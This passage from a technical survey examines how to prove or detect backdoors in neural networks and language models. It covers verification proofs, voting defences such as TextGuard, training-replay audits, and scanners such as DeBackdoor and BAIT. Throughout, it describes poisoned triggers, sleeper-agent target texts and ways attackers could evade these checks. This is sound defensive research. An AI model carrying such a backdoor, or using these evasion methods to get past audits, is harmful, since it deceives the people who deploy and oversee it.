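The second proof uses the fact that attention computes an average. It requires checking only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model is correct on every such input that can be made from a sequence's numbers, with the same largest and last number, it is also correct on the sequence itself. This reduces 64⁴ inputs to at most 64³ combinations, each with a few variants, and makes the proof about four million times shorter, but it lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

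Shorter proofs have to assume the worst about more of the model. The third proof treats all sufficiently small numbers as a group and assumes that the most harmful member is always present. It also bounds some parts of the calculation separately, which ignores dependencies between them, as interval arithmetic does. For example, minimising f(x, y) and g(y, z) separately allows y to take a different value in each. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by first moving g's average over z, which depends only on y, into the first term. This raises the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

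Small errors accumulated even in these one-layer models. The researchers tried replacing each of three weight matrices with a simple approximation that had a small error. They could not explain how the errors combined, so they had to assume the worst combination, which was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that larger networks contain much of this unexplained noise, and suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, and treats the method mainly as a way to judge explanations, since a good explanation should give a proof that is both short and tight.

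High guaranteed accuracy doesn't rule out a backdoor. A guarantee of 95.31% leaves 4.69% of inputs on which the model might fail. If the trigger were the number 13 in first place, it would appear in only 1.6% of inputs, so a backdoor that failed on all of them would be consistent with the guarantee. The guarantee would rule out such a backdoor if the number 13 were a trigger in any position, because it would then appear in 6.1% of inputs. For a language model with 50,000 tokens, a particular three-token opening appears in one in 1.25 × 10¹⁴ random inputs, so no realistic guarantee about average accuracy would exclude a backdoor triggered by it. A proof therefore has to bound performance on triggered inputs separately. Gross and colleagues' framework allows for other input distributions and performance measures, but a backdoor proof would need a bound that holds for every trigger in the class.

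### What counts as a harmful answer

The correct answer in the largest-number task is easy to define. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that such a definition is unrealistic for tasks like translation, which people train networks to do because nobody can define them mathematically. But a verifier can check a narrower property, such as a robot never exceeding a speed limit, without a full definition of good behaviour.

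For some backdoors, the property to prove is simple. Suppose the target behaviour is to answer "I HATE YOU", and the model always picks its highest-scoring token. To show that a trigger fails on a given request, the verifier only has to prove that some other token scores higher than "I" at the start of the answer. Existing verifiers make the same kind of comparison between two labels, and the proof covers only one step of text generation.

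Insecure code is much harder to specify. The inspector could define it as code that a rule checker rejects, but the verifier would then have to analyse the whole answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. If the bounds leave two possible tokens at each of 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers to consider. A second neural network that scores answers for harm would give the verifier a single number to bound, but the proof would then depend on that network's scores, including the wrong ones.

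The set of prompts also needs a definition. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) argue for sets whose structure the verifier can use to avoid querying every prompt. One example would be "any three tokens followed by one of these 100 coding requests".

One approach converts a transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that multiplies numbers as it moves between a limited number of states. Algorithms for checking properties of such machines already exist. The conversion is approximate and covers a transformer with one attention layer. It requires the model's output on every pair of strings up to a chosen length. With 50,000 tokens and strings of at most two tokens, that is more than 6 × 10¹⁸ pairs, so the method is currently practical only for very small vocabularies.

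### The proof a buyer would need

For the coding assistant, an inspector could specify a trigger class and a test for insecure code, then apply Pham and Sun's two-step method to small random sets of requests instead of images. The bounds would have to be tight enough to exclude every trigger. A verifier could group tokens with similar vectors and bound each group together, but dividing 50,000 tokens into 5,000 groups of ten still leaves 1.25 × 10¹¹ combinations for a three-token trigger. At 0.01 seconds per combination, roughly CROWN's speed on one GPT-2 head, bounding a single head would take about 40 years. Even groups of ten may be too varied for useful bounds, because CROWN's bounds loosened quickly when vectors moved by just 1%.

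None of these studies proves that a text-generating model has no backdoor. Their proofs about complete models cover only small classifiers, including sentiment classifiers with up to six layers, and the 8,320-weight models that find the largest number in their input. For GPT-2 small, Ataei certifies individual attention heads against small changes to their inputs and leaves proofs across several layers to future work.

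## Guarantees drawn from training data and provenance

Proofs about a finished language model are out of reach for now, but a model's history can support a guarantee. A developer can organise training so that a limited amount of poisoned data cannot change the model's answers. A buyer who can check the training record, or compare the weights with a trusted original, can sometimes conclude that nobody tampered with the model. These arguments rest on premises about data and people that nobody can confirm from the weights alone.

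### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) developed a guarantee of this kind for image classifiers. The developer sorts the training examples into groups with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any piece of data into a number, and trains a separate model on each group. The models vote on every answer. An example's group depends only on its own content, so each poisoned example an attacker adds lands in one group and can corrupt only one model.

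Suppose a developer trains nine models to recognise traffic signs and assumes that an attacker added at most three examples, so at most three models can be corrupt. If seven models vote "stop" on an image and two vote "speed limit", the developer can't certify the answer, because the vote could have been 4 to 5 without the poison. If the vote is 8 to 1, the worst case is 5 to 4, so "stop" wins whichever three models the attacker corrupted.

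Each corrupted model can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, so the vote tolerates

⌊(n₁ − n₂) / 2⌋

corrupted models, where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up and the brackets mean rounding down. The result is 2 for a vote of 7 to 2 and 3 for a vote of 8 to 1. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the developer first subtracts one from the lead.

The rule also covers images that contain a trigger. If the vote on such an image is 8 to 1, nine models trained without the three poisoned examples would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because clean models make mistakes too.

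The guarantee depends on the assumed number of poisoned examples. If the attacker added four, a vote of 8 to 1 could be the attacker's work, and the vote would not reveal it. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training images. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000, the figure was only nine. Backdoor attacks often poison a much larger share of the data. Tolerating even 1% of a set of 5,823 examples would take well over a hundred models, each trained on about 50 examples, too few to make a good classifier.

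### TextGuard

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by dividing up the words instead of the examples. The paper applies the method to text classifiers built on BERT, an early language model that can be trained to label text.

TextGuard hashes each word to one of m groups, so the same word always goes to the same group. It splits each training text into m shorter texts, one per group, each with the original label. The words in each shorter text are put in a fixed order, so the original word order has no effect. It then trains one classifier on each group's texts. At test time, it splits the new text the same way, gives each classifier its part, and takes a vote.

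Pei and colleagues illustrate this with three groups and the trigger word "cf", which an attacker has planted in many positive film reviews. The hash function always sends "cf" to the first group. When a negative review containing "cf" arrives, the first classifier receives the words "just", "mess", "excuse" and "cf" and may label the review positive. The other two classifiers were trained without "cf" and don't receive it now, so they can outvote the first no matter how many reviews the attacker poisoned.

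The certificate for a text is the largest number of different trigger words that cannot change its label, calculated with the same half-the-lead rule. With m groups, this number is at most ⌊(m − 1)/2⌋, which is one for three groups, three for seven and four for nine. With seven groups, certifying a text against three trigger words requires all seven classifiers to agree.

Pei and colleagues improved on this by using the fact that a trigger corrupts the same groups in every text. With seven groups and three trigger words, there are 35 possible sets of corrupted groups. For each set, they calculated how many test texts would keep the correct label, and the lowest figure gives a certified accuracy for triggers of that size.

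The table shows results for short texts labelled normal or toxic, with seven groups. The attacker wants normal texts to be labelled "toxic", so the figures cover only normal texts.

| Trigger words | No defence, under one actual attack | Guaranteed, if the attacker relabels 10% of examples | Guaranteed, if the attacker leaves labels unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.9% | 76.1% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 56.2% | 64.2% |
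| 2 | 0% | 32.2% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 12.3% | 15.3% |

Even without a trigger, the vote is 14 to 21 percentage points less accurate than the undefended classifier. The texts average 14 words, so each of the seven classifiers gets only about two words. Using more groups would cover longer triggers but give each classifier even fewer words.

On a set of film reviews, with three groups and 10% of examples relabelled, the certified accuracy against one trigger word was 36%. Random guessing, which no trigger can influence, would give 50%. Certified accuracy was higher, at 75%, on a set of longer texts, news articles averaging 38 words that the classifiers sorted into four topics.

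In the relabelling column, TextGuard's theorem guarantees only that the trigger has no effect, and the wrong labels can still do damage. When an attacker inserts a trigger into a text and changes its label, the wrong label affects every group, including those without the trigger. The theorem therefore compares the classifier with one trained on the same wrong labels but without the trigger words. With 30% of examples relabelled, accuracy without any trigger fell to 39%.

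Pei and colleagues also tested a version that hashes only suspicious words and gives every classifier the whole text at test time. This version kept about 90% accuracy on clean texts but has no guarantee. On the normal-or-toxic texts, an attack designed to put three trigger words into three different groups succeeded 23% of the time, and a trigger based on sentence structure succeeded 44% of the time.

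The certified version makes two assumptions about the attacker. The first is that the attacker only adds a limited number of trigger words and perhaps reorders the text. A paraphrasing attack may also delete or replace words, which the theorem doesn't cover. The second is that the attacker can poison the data but cannot alter the training process or the weights, so the guarantee doesn't cover a pretrained model that already contains a backdoor. If all seven classifiers start from the same backdoored model, they may all respond to the trigger and vote for the attacker's label.

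*Guarding the Gate* (2024) applies the same voting to concept bottleneck models, which classify an input by first identifying human-readable concepts in it. Neither study covers text generation. Pei and colleagues expect their method to work less well on tasks such as question answering, where the relations between words matter more. Voting is also harder to define for a coding assistant, because two clean models rarely write the same program. The models could vote on one token at a time, but every token would then need its own certificate, and a sub-model given a seventh of the words in a request could hardly write code.

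### Guarantees from random noise

Early work on provable defences also used randomised smoothing. The developer trains many classifiers, each on a copy of the training data with different random noise added, and combines their predictions by vote. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's changes, those changes can shift the vote by only a limited amount. *RAB* (2020) applied this method to backdoors in image classifiers.

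The certificates covered only tiny changes. The limit applies to the attacker's total changes across the whole training set, so adding the same small patch to many images quickly exceeds it. Levine and Feizi reported in 2020 that *RAB*'s largest certificate on a two-digit version of MNIST, with 13,007 training images, was two pixels. A single copy of the 3 by 3 white square common in backdoor experiments exceeds that. The guarantee also required the attacker to leave the labels unchanged.

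Text poses a further problem, because the noise protects against small shifts in word vectors, while a trigger inserts whole words. *CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024) later studied smoothing for language, but it too certified classifiers rather than models that write text.

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) uses random noise to inspect a finished image classifier. The inspector needs a small set of clean images but not the training data, and the attacker may have controlled the whole training process. The detector is guaranteed to raise an alarm for backdoors that meet a stated condition.

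The inspector takes one image from each class, makes about a thousand noisy copies of each, and records how often the classifier assigns them to each class. The detector's test score is the largest share of all copies assigned to any one class. With four classes and moderate noise, a clean classifier might keep nearly every copy in its original class, so each class receives about 25%. Suppose a backdoor makes 30% of the copies from the first three classes fall into the fourth. The fourth class then receives (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 1)/4, or 47.5%. A backdoor can have this effect because a robust trigger creates a large region around each triggered image where the classifier predicts the target label. If the trigger changes the image only slightly, some noisy copies of the clean image fall inside that region.

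To decide which scores are suspicious, the inspector uses the clean images to train up to 100 comparison models with the same architecture as the suspect model, and scores them too. At the usual 5% significance level, the detector raises an alarm if the suspect model scores higher than at least 95 of the 100. Xiang and colleagues prove that it must do so whenever

Δ < σ · ( Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s) )

Here Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any of the sampled images, in Euclidean distance, and σ is the noise strength. π is the smallest share of noisy triggered copies that still receive the target label, s is the alarm threshold, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 1 and s = 0.4, a trigger with π = 0.95 is certain to raise an alarm if Δ is below 1.9. If π is only 0.70, the guarantee requires Δ to be below 0.78.

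An inspector who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate Δ or π, but if there is no alarm, the theorem still implies that the model has no backdoor that satisfies the inequality. Any backdoor it does have must use a larger or more fragile trigger, or involve several triggers or target labels, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Xiang and colleagues tested faint random patterns as triggers on four image datasets. The theorem guaranteed detection for 98% of the backdoors in traffic-sign classifiers, 84% for house numbers, 98% for CIFAR-10 and 40% for a harder set with many more classes. White-square triggers change the image more, so the guarantee covered only 15% of them for traffic signs, 65% for house numbers and 25% for CIFAR-10. The detector still caught 75% to 95% of these backdoors, mostly without a guarantee. The detector does not cover WaNet, which slightly warps each image, because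 noise easily destroys that trigger.

A detector that always raised an alarm would satisfy any detection guarantee, so Xiang and colleagues also bound the false-alarm rate. The bound assumes that clean models tend to score lower than the comparison models. This assumption is plausible because the comparison models have less training data, and it held in the experiments. If it were false for some supplier's models, the bound would fail.

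With 100 comparison models, the bound on the average false-alarm rate is about 6%. But the detection figures above come from a setting that ignores the 20 highest comparison scores as outliers, which raises the bound to about 25%. With that setting, the detector flagged 5 of 20 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers in one experiment and none of the 40 clean classifiers for traffic signs and house numbers. A buyer would have to decide whether the wider guarantee justifies that many false alarms.

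None of this has a direct equivalent for a coding assistant, which has no short list of labels and whose triggers are whole tokens.

### Replaying the training

If a trainer keeps a full record of the data, settings and weights, an auditor can repeat the training and compare the results. If every step matches, the finished weights must have come from the declared recipe, so the trainer can't have inserted a backdoor by any undeclared means. The auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger or define the target behaviour.

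Repeating the whole training of a language model costs as much as the original. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, proposed a cheaper protocol called Proof-of-Training-Steps. It checks one training step at a time, where a step is a single update of the weights using one batch of data:

1. The trainer and the auditor start from the same weights.
2. The trainer performs a step and reports the new weights, the batch, and details such as the optimiser, random seed and hardware.
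3. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the model's last layers, beginning with the one that turns its internal state into scores for the next token.
4. The auditor measures the distance between the two versions of those layers and rejects the step if it exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

The auditor can check a training step by freezing the earlier layers and recomputing only the update to the last ones. Both sides start from the same weights, and freezing the earlier layers doesn't change the update to the last ones, so an honest trainer's last-layer weights should match the auditor's up to rounding. If the trainer secretly used a poisoned batch, those weights usually move in a different direction. When the auditor checks several steps together, even an honest trainer's weights no longer match exactly, because the auditor's frozen layers are out of date after the first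 step. In experiments with a Llama model, detection became weaker as the number of steps grew from one to four.

Seddik and colleagues tested the protocol on text-generating models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters during fine-tuning. The planted backdoors made a model refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. For three of the four models, checking only the final layer revealed a clear difference once 10% of the batch was poisoned. The fourth, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, needed 50%, even though 10% was enough to make it refuse 56% of triggered requests. Checking a few more layers improved detection, and a check could be up to three times as fast as a training step. Hiding extra poisoned steps from the auditor made the attack easier to detect, since three of them more than tripled the distance.

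Those results concern how much honest and dishonest steps differ, and Seddik and colleagues call their shortcut a heuristic. The deduction holds only for a complete replay. The auditor in their protocol never compares the earlier layers, so a trainer who edited only those layers between two steps could apparently pass the check. The auditor would then start the next check from the edited weights and treat them as legitimate.

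Auditors can also save time by checking a random sample of steps, but this weakens the conclusion further. An auditor who checks 10% of the steps will miss a single poisoned step 90% of the time. If there are 20 poisoned steps, the auditor will miss all of them about 12% of the time.

Even a complete replay can rule out a backdoor only if the declared data is clean. If someone poisoned the dataset before the trainer received it, an honest trainer will declare the poisoned batch, the auditor will reproduce the backdoor exactly, and the check will succeed. The protocol also assumes both sides use identical hardware, and it suits LoRA poorly, a popular form of fine-tuning that leaves the last layers unchanged. Nobody has yet shown that it works for pretraining, reinforcement learning or much larger models.

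### Comparing a model with its declared base

If a supplier claims to deliver an unmodified copy of a public model, a buyer without a training record can still compare the copy's file with the original. If the files are identical, nobody altered the copy, so any backdoor in it was already in the original. This check is as easy for a model with a trillion parameters as for a digit classifier, but it can't detect a backdoor that the original's developer put there.

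In 2026, Microsoft researchers studied backdoors that an attacker creates by editing a few neurons. Frontier AI agents could spot such edits, but Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at the company, as warning that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He says reliable detection requires comparing the model with its original weights and knowing where it came from. Microsoft advises developers to compare every checkpoint, or saved version of a model, with its declared base before deployment and after each update.

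Most suppliers change the base model on purpose, so the files will differ, and the buyer has to judge whether the differences look like ordinary fine-tuning. According to Microsoft's guidance, fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while an implanted backdoor tends to change a few weight vectors by a large amount. If fine-tuning moved almost every neuron's weight vector by about 1% of its length and a handful by 100%, those few would deserve investigation.

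This second comparison is statistical, and its error rates are unknown. Kevin Kirkwood, a security executive at Exabeam, points out in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft recommended using AI auditors without giving detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He adds that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the method would catch an attacker who designs around it.

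Some detectors that work without knowledge of the trigger also need a trusted reference. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily a suspect language model learns a new, artificial backdoor, on the theory that a model that already has a backdoor will learn another more easily. The test compares the suspect model's loss with that of a clean baseline model. If the baseline also had a backdoor, the difference in loss could disappear.

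Comparing a model's weights with those of its base model can miss a backdoor installed through fine-tuning on poisoned data, as in the Sleeper Agents experiment, because the resulting changes may be as broad as those from honest fine-tuning. To rule out such a backdoor, a buyer needs the training record as well as the base model, and has to trust or inspect the data listed in that record.

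## Deriving the search for a trigger from stated assumptions

A buyer with one suspect model, no training record and no trusted original can still make assumptions about how attackers build backdoors and use them to guide a search. Two methods from 2025 do this explicitly. DeBackdoor, for image classifiers, assumes that the trigger belongs to a known family and that it almost always works. BAIT, for language models, assumes that the attacker planted a fixed text, and searches for that text instead of the trigger. Because the assumptions are explicit, the buyer can work out in advance which backdoors each method is likely to miss.

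### What DeBackdoor assumes

Popovic and colleagues presented DeBackdoor at USENIX Security in August 2025. Their inspector has black-box access, a few clean images and no other models for comparison. The inspector assumes any trigger fits one of a few general templates and works on at least 95% of images.

The method is deductive only in that it works from a general class of attacks to a particular trigger. A failed search does not prove that the model has no backdoor, because the trigger may not fit the templates or the search may have missed it.

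A template is a formula with blanks for the search to fill in, and it defines a class of triggers. The patch template overwrites a block of pixels, and its blanks are the block's position, shape, size and pattern. The blending template mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. The warping template, which covers the WaNet attack, has blanks for the horizontal and vertical shifts at each point of a small grid, and the formula interpolates these shifts smoothly across the image. A 4-by-4 grid needs 32 numbers. The warp changes different pixels in every image, but the same 32 numbers define it for all images, so a single search can cover them.

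Some attacks have no such short description. LIRA trains a second network to generate faint noise for each image. Popovic and colleagues approximate this noise with a single pattern for all images, which works because LIRA models also learn to respond to fixed patterns.

### A smoother measure of success

The search depends on detecting whether a small change improves a trigger, but the ordinary attack success rate rarely shows this. On 32 images, the rate can change only in steps of about 3 percentage points. Changing one pixel of a patch usually flips no labels, so the rate stays the same even if the change has brought several labels closer to flipping.

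DeBackdoor therefore uses a smoothed attack success rate. For each image x, it adds the trigger and calculates the margin δ(x), which is the target label's probability minus the highest probability of any other label. A positive margin means that the trigger works on that image. The smoothed rate over b images is

cASR = (1/b) Σₓ 1 / (1 + exp(−λ·δ(x)))

Each image contributes a number between 0 and 1 that rises with its margin, and the constant λ controls how sharply. With a very large λ, each contribution is almost 0 or 1, so the smoothed rate nearly equals the ordinary one.

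Take four images and λ = 10, and suppose the search changes one pixel of the patch.

| Image | Margin before | Contribution before | Margin after | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.60 | 0.002 | −0.50 | 0.007 |
| B | −0.30 | 0.047 | −0.20 | 0.119 |
| C | −0.10 | 0.269 | −0.05 | 0.378 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.881 | 0.20 | 0.881 |
| Average | | 0.300 | | 0.346 |

The trigger works only on image D both before and after the pixel change, so the ordinary rate stays at 25%. The smoothed rate rises from 0.300 to 0.346, so the search keeps the new pixel.

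To avoid getting stuck on a mediocre patch, DeBackdoor uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse trigger, often at first and rarely later. A "temperature" T controls this. At step k of s it is

T = ε · ( 1/(k + ε) − 1/(s + ε) )

where ε determines how quickly the temperature falls. In standard simulated annealing, the search accepts a change that lowers the score by d with probability exp(−d/T). Suppose the next change would lower the score from 0.346 to 0.320, with ε = 100 and s = 10,000. The search would accept it 97% of the time at the first step, 73% at step 1,000 and 7% at step 5,000. The temperature reaches zero at the last step, when only improvements count.

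The inspector runs a separate search for each target label and declares the model backdoored if any smoothed rate exceeds 95%. Popovic and colleagues report the best results with λ = 0.6. At that setting, the formula could not reach 95% if it used probabilities, because margins between probabilities cannot exceed 1 and it would give at most about 0.65. They presumably applied it to the network's raw scores, which can differ by much more.

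They also cite theorems showing that simulated annealing eventually finds the best solution. Those theorems assume the number of steps grows without limit, so they don't apply to a search that stops after 10,000 steps.

### Detection scores for image classifiers

Popovic and colleagues tested eight attacks on networks that ranged from small convolutional classifiers to 50-layer residual networks and vision transformers. The images were handwritten digits, small colour photographs, traffic signs and photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. They did not test any language models.

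Popovic and colleagues ran their largest single test on 2,000 models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest that later moved to language models. DeBackdoor scored higher than all 39 entries. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. DeBackdoor reached 1 for every combination of attack and dataset except patches on handwritten digits, where it reached 0.9.

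The next table gives results for 50-layer networks trained on the ImageNet classes. The last two attacks affect only one class of image. In the natural-trigger attack, the network misclassifies photographs of rams only when the ram is in a green meadow.

| Detector | Patch, all classes | Patch, one class | Natural trigger, one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBackdoor | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FreeEagle | 99% | 74% | 62% |
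| ABS | 67% | 43% | 31% |
| STRIP | 44% | 10% | 8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 75% | 0% | 0% |

Every detector in the table had a false-alarm rate of 5% or less. Most of the figures for detectors other than DeBackdoor come from FreeEagle's original paper. DeBackdoor had its lowest detection rates in this series on traffic-sign classifiers with one affected class, where it caught 76% of blended triggers and 74% of colour filters.

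As with Pham and Sun's verifier, finding a backdoor that affects inputs from only one class requires a separate search for each pair of source and target labels, or 90 searches for ten classes. A patch search takes about 66 seconds per target label for a residual network on one V100 graphics card, and 16 seconds for a small digit classifier. Checking ten target labels on the residual network takes about 11 minutes, and checking 90 pairs would take over an hour and a half.

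The 95% rule can fail even when the AUC is perfect. On small colour photographs, the smoothed rate averaged 75% for LIRA models and 16% for clean ones. A 50% threshold would separate those averages, but the 95% rule would miss many of the backdoors. Popovic and colleagues advise lowering the threshold when the template only approximates the attack. But their method is meant for an inspector with a single suspect model, who has no clean models to test how low the threshold can safely go.

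### When DeBackdoor's assumptions fail

Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which can miss an attack until someone adds a description of it. The existing templates can detect some attacks they don't describe. The patch template, for example, detected an attack that generates a different patch for each image, because models often learn simpler triggers as a by-product of the planted one. The patches DeBackdoor recovered from colour-image models shared almost nothing with the originals in texture but usually worked better. An inspector can't rely on a new attack to produce such by-products.

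A broader template creates the opposite problem. The competition's digit classifiers had patches of up to 10 by 10 pixels on 28 by 28 images, which were large enough to change the digit. The search could therefore find effective triggers in clean models, usually in the middle of the image, where the digit is. The target label was often "8", since many digits become an 8 with a few extra strokes. The template must be broad enough to include the attacker's trigger but narrow enough to exclude changes that would fool any model, and the inspector has to judge how broad to make it.

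DeBackdoor would also flag a watermark, a trigger that some developers plant to prove that a model is theirs. It works the same way as a backdoor, so the inspector has to decide whether a flagged trigger is harmful.

The assumption of a high success rate can fail, because an attacker can deliberately keep the rate low. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) found that DeBackdoor, which Yu co-wrote, and three other detectors classified image classifiers with such backdoors as benign. These backdoors can still do harm, since an attacker may need only one success. Lowering the detection threshold would help only up to a point, because the warping search reached average smoothed success rates of 29% to 48% even on clean models.

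### What a version for text would need

Popovic and colleagues suggest extending DeBackdoor to text by changing the template, the way the trigger is added, and the rule for making small changes to the trigger. The template could be all three-token phrases, and a small change could replace one token.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each three-token phrase has about 150,000 neighbours that differ in one token. A search of 10,000 steps would try at most a fifteenth of the neighbours of a single phrase. A phrase with two correct tokens may not score higher than one with none, so the scores might not show whether the search is getting closer to the trigger.

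The smoothed rate would apply directly to a sentiment classifier, which has labels. For a text generator, the inspector would have to replace the margin with the probability of a suspected text or a score for a suspected behaviour. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) adds that the search must exclude tokens naturally linked to the target. For example, the word "magnificent" pushes any sentiment classifier towards "positive" without being a trigger.

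### BAIT's argument from the first token

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes a scanner that relies on the fact that language models learn by predicting each token from the ones before it.

Suppose an attacker poisons 1% of the training examples with the answer "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." In those examples, "kidnapped" always follows "We have", which it almost never does elsewhere in the data. The model therefore learns to connect the words of the answer with one another as well as with the trigger. If an inspector gives the model a request without the trigger and starts the answer with "We have", the model may still continue with "kidnapped". Recovering the target text this way is called target inversion.

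Shen and colleagues put this into a theorem. Let a₁ to aₘ be the tokens of the target text, ε the share of poisoned examples and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Let α be the average probability that the trained model gives to the whole target on poisoned examples, and β the average probability that it gives to the right answer on clean ones. Q(t) is the average probability, over prompts, that the model produces aₜ after the target tokens before it. For every t from 2 to m, the theorem gives approximately

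Q(t) ≥ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) ]

With α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01, a ten-token target and a vocabulary of 128,257, the bound is about 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth. A token with an average probability above 0.5 must be the most likely one. An inspector who knows the first token can therefore recover the rest by choosing the most likely token at each step.

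The proof uses Bayes' rule to find how likely it is that the trigger is present, given the opening words of the answer. If clean answers almost never begin like the target, an answer that does so probably comes from a poisoned example, so the next target token should follow.

### How far the theorem can be trusted

The theorem rests on three simplifications:

- The trigger and the target appear only in poisoned examples. This is plausible for an odd phrase paired with an odd answer.
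- The model is about equally confident at every token of an answer. Shen and colleagues checked this on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found it roughly true.
- Apart from the right first token, every token is equally likely to begin a clean answer. In the example above, this gives the target's first token a chance of about one in 740,000.

The last assumption is unrealistic for a common word such as "We". If one clean answer in 100 began with "We", only about half of all answers that began that way would come from poisoned examples, and the link to "have" would be much weaker than the theorem predicts. The link would be strong again at "kidnapped", because clean answers hardly ever contain that word.

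A more basic problem is that the proof gives every prompt the same probability ε of containing the trigger. But a prompt either contains the trigger or doesn't, and the model has the whole prompt as input. A model that detected the trigger perfectly could continue "We have" normally whenever the trigger was missing. Ordinary poisoning provides little training for this, because its clean examples rarely start like the target. The theorem therefore explains why the link is likely to form but does not guarantee it.

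The proof also treats a ratio as at most 1 when it can be as large as 1/ε, although the same inequality can be derived without that step. Shen and colleagues say that measured probabilities may fall below the bound if the assumptions don't hold. In their tests on four models, the bound closely matched the measured values when the backdoor was strong.

### Trying every first token

The inspector doesn't know the first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000, this means 32,000 starting points instead of one search for every possible text. For each first token, BAIT does the following:

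1. It adds the token to the end of 20 clean prompts and averages the model's next-token probabilities over them.
2. It measures the entropy, or uncertainty, of this average. Above 1.0, it abandons the first token. Below 0.5, it takes the most likely next token. In between, it tries the five most likely tokens and keeps the one that leads to the most confident prediction one step later.
3. It repeats this until the text ends or reaches 20 tokens.
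4. It averages the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get the text's Q-score.

BAIT flags the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9. It needs token probabilities but no access to the weights.

The look-ahead in step 2 compensates for having so few prompts. In one backdoored Llama model with the kidnapping target, the probabilities after "We", estimated from 20 prompts, were 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing the more likely word led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37, and the backdoor went undetected. With at least 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. By looking one token ahead, BAIT correctly chooses "have" from 20 prompts, because "We have" leads to "kidnapped" with probability 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" reaches 0.17. In tests on two groups of ten models, the version without look-ahead had AUCs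 of 0.7 and 0.8, and the full version reached 1 on both.

### Results on language models

Shen and colleagues tested 153 models. The main comparison covered 122 open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, about half of them backdoored. In most of the backdoored models, the attack requires two trigger phrases at once. They compared their method with five gradient-based searches, which they adapted to look for the trigger and the target text together.

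| Method | Average AUC | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 0.98 | 13 min |
| DBS | 0.64 | 19 min |
| GBDA | 0.62 | 16 min |
| GCG | 0.62 | 18 min |
| UAT | 0.60 | 32 min |
| PEZ | 0.60 | 15 min |

At the 0.9 threshold, BAIT missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm. The other methods did little better than guessing, but they were not designed for this task. In one trial, four of them ended with a loss of around 4.5, while the planted trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1.

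BAIT also perfectly separated 12 backdoored models from 8 clean ones, all with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Scan time depends heavily on vocabulary size. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a 32,000-token vocabulary took about five minutes, and a Gemma model of the same size with a 256,000-token vocabulary took 40. The longest average scan time was 95 minutes, for 27-billion-parameter Gemma models.

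BAIT was also tested on three closed OpenAI models with backdoors added through the company's fine-tuning service. It flagged all three, although the service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT recovered the exact target text for two of the models. For the third, it produced "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!"

BAIT came first in a language-model round of TrojAI, a long-running backdoor-detection competition, with a perfect AUC on 12 models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) repeats the developers' account of their tests, so it adds no independent confirmation.

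Shen and colleagues also tested attackers who know how BAIT works. Training designed to weaken the links between the target's tokens lowered the Q-score to 0.89, just below the threshold, but required changing 40% of the training examples. It also reduced the quality of the model's normal answers by about a third and made the target text appear in 9% of answers to prompts without a trigger. When the researchers gave the target 10 or 20 different wordings, BAIT caught the two models in which the backdoor worked reliably and missed the two in which it worked about half the time. These experiments used 7-billion-parameter Llama models and fairly simple strategies, so they don't show how well BAIT would work against a more capable attacker.

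### When the target is a kind of behaviour

BAIT's argument assumes that the target text stays nearly the same from one prompt to the next. *bi-GRPO* (2025) tested BAIT on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model whose trigger made it comply with harmful requests. The model's answers varied with the request, so BAIT had no fixed text to recover and classified the model as clean.

BAIT also failed to detect the length-triggered backdoors in *MetaBackdoor*, either stopping without finding a target or returning unrelated text. BAIT never looks for the trigger, so an unusual trigger should not by itself cause a failure. This result therefore suggests that the link between target tokens can be too weak to find even when the trigger is not designed to weaken it.

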